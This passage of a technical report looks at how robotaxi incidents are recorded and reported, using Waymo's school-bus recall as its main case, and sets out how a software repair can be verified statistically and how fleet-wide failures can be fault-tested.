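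The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news. Its entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* has an AI-generated summary and explanation. The explanation classifies the stoppage as an incident because disrupting city traffic counts as harm to critical infrastructure. Under the AI Act's wording, the stoppage probably wouldn't count as an incident even if the Act covered robotaxis, because the disruption must be serious and irreversible, and Wuhan's roads reopened.

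The OECD entry also attributes the harm to the "AI system's malfunction or failure". That is a guess, since Baidu hasn't published a cause. The entry lists object detection as a task of the system, which is true of any robotaxi but could lead a researcher to file the stoppage under perception failures. The AI Incident Database entry is worded more carefully and describes the failure only as "reported".

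Neither entry gives the software version, how long the cars stood still or how many were operating normally. The databases are limited to what their sources know. They are useful for finding cases and noticing similar incidents elsewhere, and a reviewer at another robotaxi company would benefit from searching them. They are a bad basis for estimating trends, because the number of entries depends on what journalists find interesting. Journalists are more likely to report on a robotaxi stuck in San Francisco than a pallet robot stuck in an Ohio warehouse.

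### What aviation does about near misses

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Britain has a similar scheme, CHIRP, run by an independent charity.

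NASA can run a confidential reporting scheme because it doesn't punish anyone. A pilot who misheard an instruction has more reason to tell NASA than to tell the regulator. A regulator needs both mandatory and confidential reports. Mandatory reports are better at establishing that a defined event happened, since a company that hides one breaks the law, but they encourage companies to write as little as the form allows. Confidential reports tend to explain why something went wrong, but they can't show how often it happens because they come only from people who choose to write.

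Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss reporting system for AI. Aviation's system would need some changes, because a robotaxi has no pilot to write the report. Remote assistants, field technicians and warehouse workers see the near misses instead. After the Cruise crash, a confidential channel would have given the remote operator who noticed the bumps somewhere to report them.

Removing names also works less well in a small industry. The Assembly's paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so a report about a driverless taxi blocking a San Francisco fire engine would identify the company even without its name. An operator might agree to take part only if the reports could not be used against it, but that could also protect a company that ignores a known danger. Aviation's approach seems right here too. It protects employees who report honest mistakes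 and still requires companies to report serious events.

Machines can report some near misses without any human witness. Many airlines already analyse flight data for events such as unstable landings and pool the results with names removed. Companies that operate robot fleets could do the same with hard braking, safety-layer stops and close passes. They would have to agree on definitions first, or the company with the most sensitive detector would again appear the most dangerous.

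### What companies object to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, opposes continuing NHTSA's order in its current form. It wants to end reporting for Level 2 systems and exclude minor damage, noting that repairs after even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors. It also wants to shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in the UN rule on driver assistance.

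The Alliance objects mainly to the cost. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, or about 19,200 hours and $2.4 million in labour. The Alliance replies that companies must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it is reportable, and that manufacturers already receive a great many claims and notices. Under an older rule, they submitted about 18,000 a year to NHTSA, covering injury, death and property damage.

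The Alliance is right that NHTSA's estimate leaves out this work, but the added cost looks small. If each of those 18,000 cases took two hours to check, checking would add about $4.5 million at NHTSA's wage rate. Reporting and checking together would then cost around 44 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles that the Alliance says were sold for the 2025 model year. Ten times as much checking would raise the total to about $3 per vehicle. The burden could be heavier for a start-up with 20 test vehicles, although it would have far fewer crashes to examine.

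The Alliance makes a stronger point when it argues that reports without mileage or fleet size can't support valid comparisons, and NHTSA largely agrees. But the remedy would be to collect those figures too, which would widen the reporting duty. Removing Level 2 reports would also leave less information about systems now available in roughly half of new cars. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects that NHTSA has already gone too far by dropping Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away.

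The Alliance would support national data collection if it replaced separate state and local reporting. A single form would save companies work and help researchers. Under the current federal order, however, this change would end California's immobilisation and stoppage reports without replacing them. A national form that covered long stoppages, blocked emergency vehicles and miles driven would be a much better replacement.

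## Checking that a repair worked and testing for fleet-wide failure

After a company finds the cause of a failure and changes its software, someone still has to show that the change worked. A few weeks without the failure may only mean that the same situation hasn't come up again. Engineers normally write down what counts as the failure, replay the recorded cases with the new software, vary them in simulation, and release the software to part of the fleet while they watch for the old fault and new ones. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses shows how hard this is, even for a company that owns every car and can update them all within two weeks.

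### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo robotaxis breaking this rule 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. News of a similar case in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

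Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes inferred that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

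The timeline combines this filing with dates from the school district and federal agencies. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes the 1 December violation, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists the next four. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* covers the March violation.

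| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The faulty release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first event that the company later links to the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update in stages |
| 1 December | A Waymo passes an Austin bus whose red lights have been flashing for nearly a minute |
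| 10 December | Waymo files a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations in Austin |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more |
| 25 March | Another |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

Five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that the update was in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo was still installing the update, so the cars may have been running the old version, and these five violations don't show that the update failed. Waymo could check which version each car was running at the time. An unfinished release can't explain the violations from 1 December onwards.

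Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is not public. If it includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, there were at least 20 later ones, but the timeline above lists only seven. The query is not a finding that the repair failed.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because a citation usually needs a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and schools close for much of the summer.

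### Deciding what counts as the failure

Waymo's recall defines the defect narrowly, as driving on too early after stopping or starting to stop for a school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) uses a much broader definition, which includes passing a bus at any time while its stop arm is out. Engineers need the narrow definition to check that they have removed a particular fault, but checking whether children can cross the road safely requires the broad one.

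Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, including at least seven that Waymo had not linked to it. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations in a period starting in May 2025, three months before the faulty release, according to Education Week (2026). The update could therefore have fixed this fault and left other causes in place.

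One of those causes involved a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of the violation on 12 January. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

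The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years. Waymo's update stopped its cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still. That probably would not have helped here, because the car had already stopped and asked the agent. A repair for this case might keep the car waiting while its cameras still detect a stop arm, or require a second agent to agree. Either would make cars wait longer when remote staff are busy. Much of Waymo's San Francisco fleet blocked the streets in December 2025 because of such waits.

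A better failure condition would be that a car passes a bus whose red lights are flashing or whose stop arm is out, whatever the reason. This covers errors by the software or the remote staff, and any fault nobody has found yet.

### From replay to the street

With that condition written down, engineers can replay the recorded violations to check that the old software fails and the new software keeps the vehicle stopped. Because replay can't show what happens after the first changed decision, they then rebuild the scenes in simulation and vary them. Four directions of approach, three road layouts, five kinds of bus, four light conditions and three kinds of answer from the remote agent (right, wrong and late) give 720 scenes. The remote answers are easy to leave out, but a simulation in which the agent is always right would never reproduce the 12 January violation.

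Passing all 720 scenes doesn't give a failure rate for real streets, because the engineers chose the scenes. A test with real buses has the same limitation. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. According to the district's transport director, two or three more violations followed the test. The test could show whether the cars recognised each maker's lights and stop arms, but a parking lot has no ordinary traffic, such as the four other vehicles that drove past the bus on 12 January before the remote agent replied.

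A staged release can be a better test if the company chooses the early cars at random. Cars with the old and new software then meet the same buses in the same weather. Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of encounters, and the old software fails five times and the new software never does. If the versions were equally good, the chance that all five failures would fall on the old one is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

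At one failure in 1,000 encounters, each group would need about 5,000 encounters to produce this result. Leaving half the fleet with a known fault near children just to collect five failures would be wrong. The company can count something milder and more common instead, such as a car creeping forward while the stop arm is out. It can also run the new software on a car without letting the software drive, and record when it would have moved the car.

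The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That was reasonable while the update was new, but much less so after the violation on 1 December. Putting safety drivers in the cars during those hours would have protected the children and still let Waymo collect evidence.

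Reviewers should also check whether the repair made anything worse. Waymo reduced the influence of a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses, so it should check whether the cars now block traffic by stopping behind empty, parked buses. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which change caused any improvement or new problem.

### How many clean encounters are enough

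The 95% upper limit of about 3/n, used earlier to estimate missed failures, also applies here if each encounter is independent. It is the failure rate p at which the chance of n clean encounters in a row falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 clean encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A fleet with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run that long. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, or 1 in 630 for the same 3,000. Five failures raise it to 10.5/n, or 1 in 285.

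NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the n in this formula. Without that number, outsiders can only count violations per week. Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 a week between 19 August and 14 November. There were about five weeks of school between the end of the staged release and 12 January, allowing three weeks for holidays. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in that time, and it recorded five. Even if the update had done nothing, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. These counts can't show whether the update helped, and they depend on how much Waymo was driving in each period.

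Encounters also differ in how much they can teach. A car that passes the same bus at the same stop every morning learns little from the fiftieth pass. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of encounters at each stop and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If 3,000 encounters come from 60 stops with 50 each, and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only about 278 independent ones. Engineers can rarely measure ρ well when failures are rare, so they should try several values.

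| How the 3,000 clean encounters are made up | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, in one city, with one software version | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 stops with 50 encounters each, ρ = 0.2 | About 1 in 93 |
| 200 in each of 15 cities | 1 in 67 for any one city alone |
| 500 with each of six software versions | 1 in 167 for the latest version alone |

The last three rows treat each weakness separately, but a real fleet usually has all of them. Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August 2026, and its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A clean record across all 15 would be evidence of a low failure rate for that mix of cities, but much weaker evidence of a low rate in a new city with different buses and roads.

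Strictly, each software release restarts the count, because even a small change can introduce a new failure. The August 2025 release altered how cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and this was enough to make them drive past school buses. If the new version makes the same decisions as the old one when engineers replay thousands of recorded encounters, they can reasonably carry over some of the earlier evidence, though how much is a matter of judgement.

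A comparison with human drivers also needs a rate per encounter. Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that Austin has issued for passing school buses. A police official for the district responded that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. That comparison is also unfair, because it treats the whole fleet as one driver, and a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But the official's point about learning from a citation is reasonable, since Waymo can change the behaviour of every car at once.

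### When a restriction takes the place of a repair

A company can also stop a failure by avoiding the conditions in which it occurs. After a Waymo drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. The restriction was sensible, but it also keeps the number of times the cars meet a flooded road close to zero, so months without another flooded car would be no evidence that the software can handle floods.

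A failure can recur in a different form after a repair, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into these zones six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered construction lanes by driving between the cones. Even if the cars had passed a replay of the Phoenix cases, engineers would have learned little about how they handled gaps between cones. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide, and by the end of November it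 had no final repair.

### Testing for fleet-wide failure

Operators can't wait for 3,000 city-wide stoppages, so they have to create the conditions themselves, which engineers call fault injection. For a robotaxi fleet, the obvious faults to inject are a cut network, slow remote assistance and many dark traffic signals. Testers should try each fault alone and then in combination, because a fleet can handle each one separately and still fail badly when two occur together.

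A test might involve 200 robotaxis in one district. Each car normally requests help once an hour, but when the traffic lights are out, each moving car requests it every five minutes. Remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute, or 30 when the testers slow them down. Cars without a connection keep driving until they need help.

| Fault | Cars waiting for an answer |
|---|---|
| Dark signals | A few, as 40 requests a minute meet 60 answers |
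| Slow remote assistance | Hardly any, as about 3 requests a minute meet 30 answers |
| Network cut for 10 minutes | 31 by the end of the cut |
| Dark signals and slow remote assistance | Levels off at 50 |
| Both of these, then a 10-minute network cut | 180 by the end of the cut |

The fourth row uses the same queue equation as the earlier staffing example:

$$0.2\,(200 - q) = 30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 50$$

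In the last row, 68 cars are still waiting ten minutes after the network returns, and the queue won't fall below 50 until the signals come back or the staff speed up. These numbers depend on assumed request rates, which a real operator can replace with rates from its own logs.

Testers should agree on the measures and pass marks before they start. Time to detection runs from when they cause the fault until staff recognise it. The starting time is known exactly in a test, but seldom in a real incident.

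Machines in unsafe places are best counted in vehicle-minutes, so that five cars blocking a junction for 20 minutes count the same as 50 cars blocking it for two. The testers first have to define an unsafe place, which clearly includes an expressway lane or a fire station exit but not a legal parking space.

The longest wait matters more than the average, both for cars and for people phoning the operator. If 99 callers get through in ten seconds and one waits 50 minutes, the average is only 40 seconds, but the caller who waited 50 minutes may be a firefighter. Time to clear should run until the last car has left the road, including any that need towing.

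Reviewers need to know how complete the surviving log is for each car, as well as for the whole fleet. If 200 cars each record one status message a second during a ten-minute network cut, there should be 120,000 messages. If 114,000 of them (95%) are recovered, the missing 6,000 could be the entire record of ten cars, and those may be the ten that blocked the road.

### What simulation and live drills can each show

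Simulation can cover thousands of combinations, including some too dangerous to try on real streets, such as an ambulance trapped behind a line of stopped cars. Engineers can find the point at which a slightly slower answer turns a short queue into a long one. But a simulation includes only the connections its builders thought of. One that treated Waymo's depots, emergency hotline and remote assistance as separate would not have shown how all three had problems together during the San Francisco power cut.

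Live drills can reveal such connections because they use the real staff, phones and software. But they are small, and staff who know about a drill will probably respond faster than usual. Testers can make drills safer by testing each fault separately. Cars parked in a depot can send hundreds of practice requests to remote staff, as long as other staff remain free for real ones. Testers can cut the connection to a few cars with safety drivers on quiet roads. They should test responses to unlit traffic lights on a closed site, since a car that treated a working red light as unlit could drive into cross traffic.

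Ten drills in a row without a failure prove little about the failure rate, since the 95% upper limit is still about 26%. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults and correcting the simulation. If the simulation predicts that the streets will clear in 10 minutes and a drill with the same number of cars takes 40, engineers can compare the two timelines, find which steps took longer than predicted, and simulate the combined faults again with the corrected figures.
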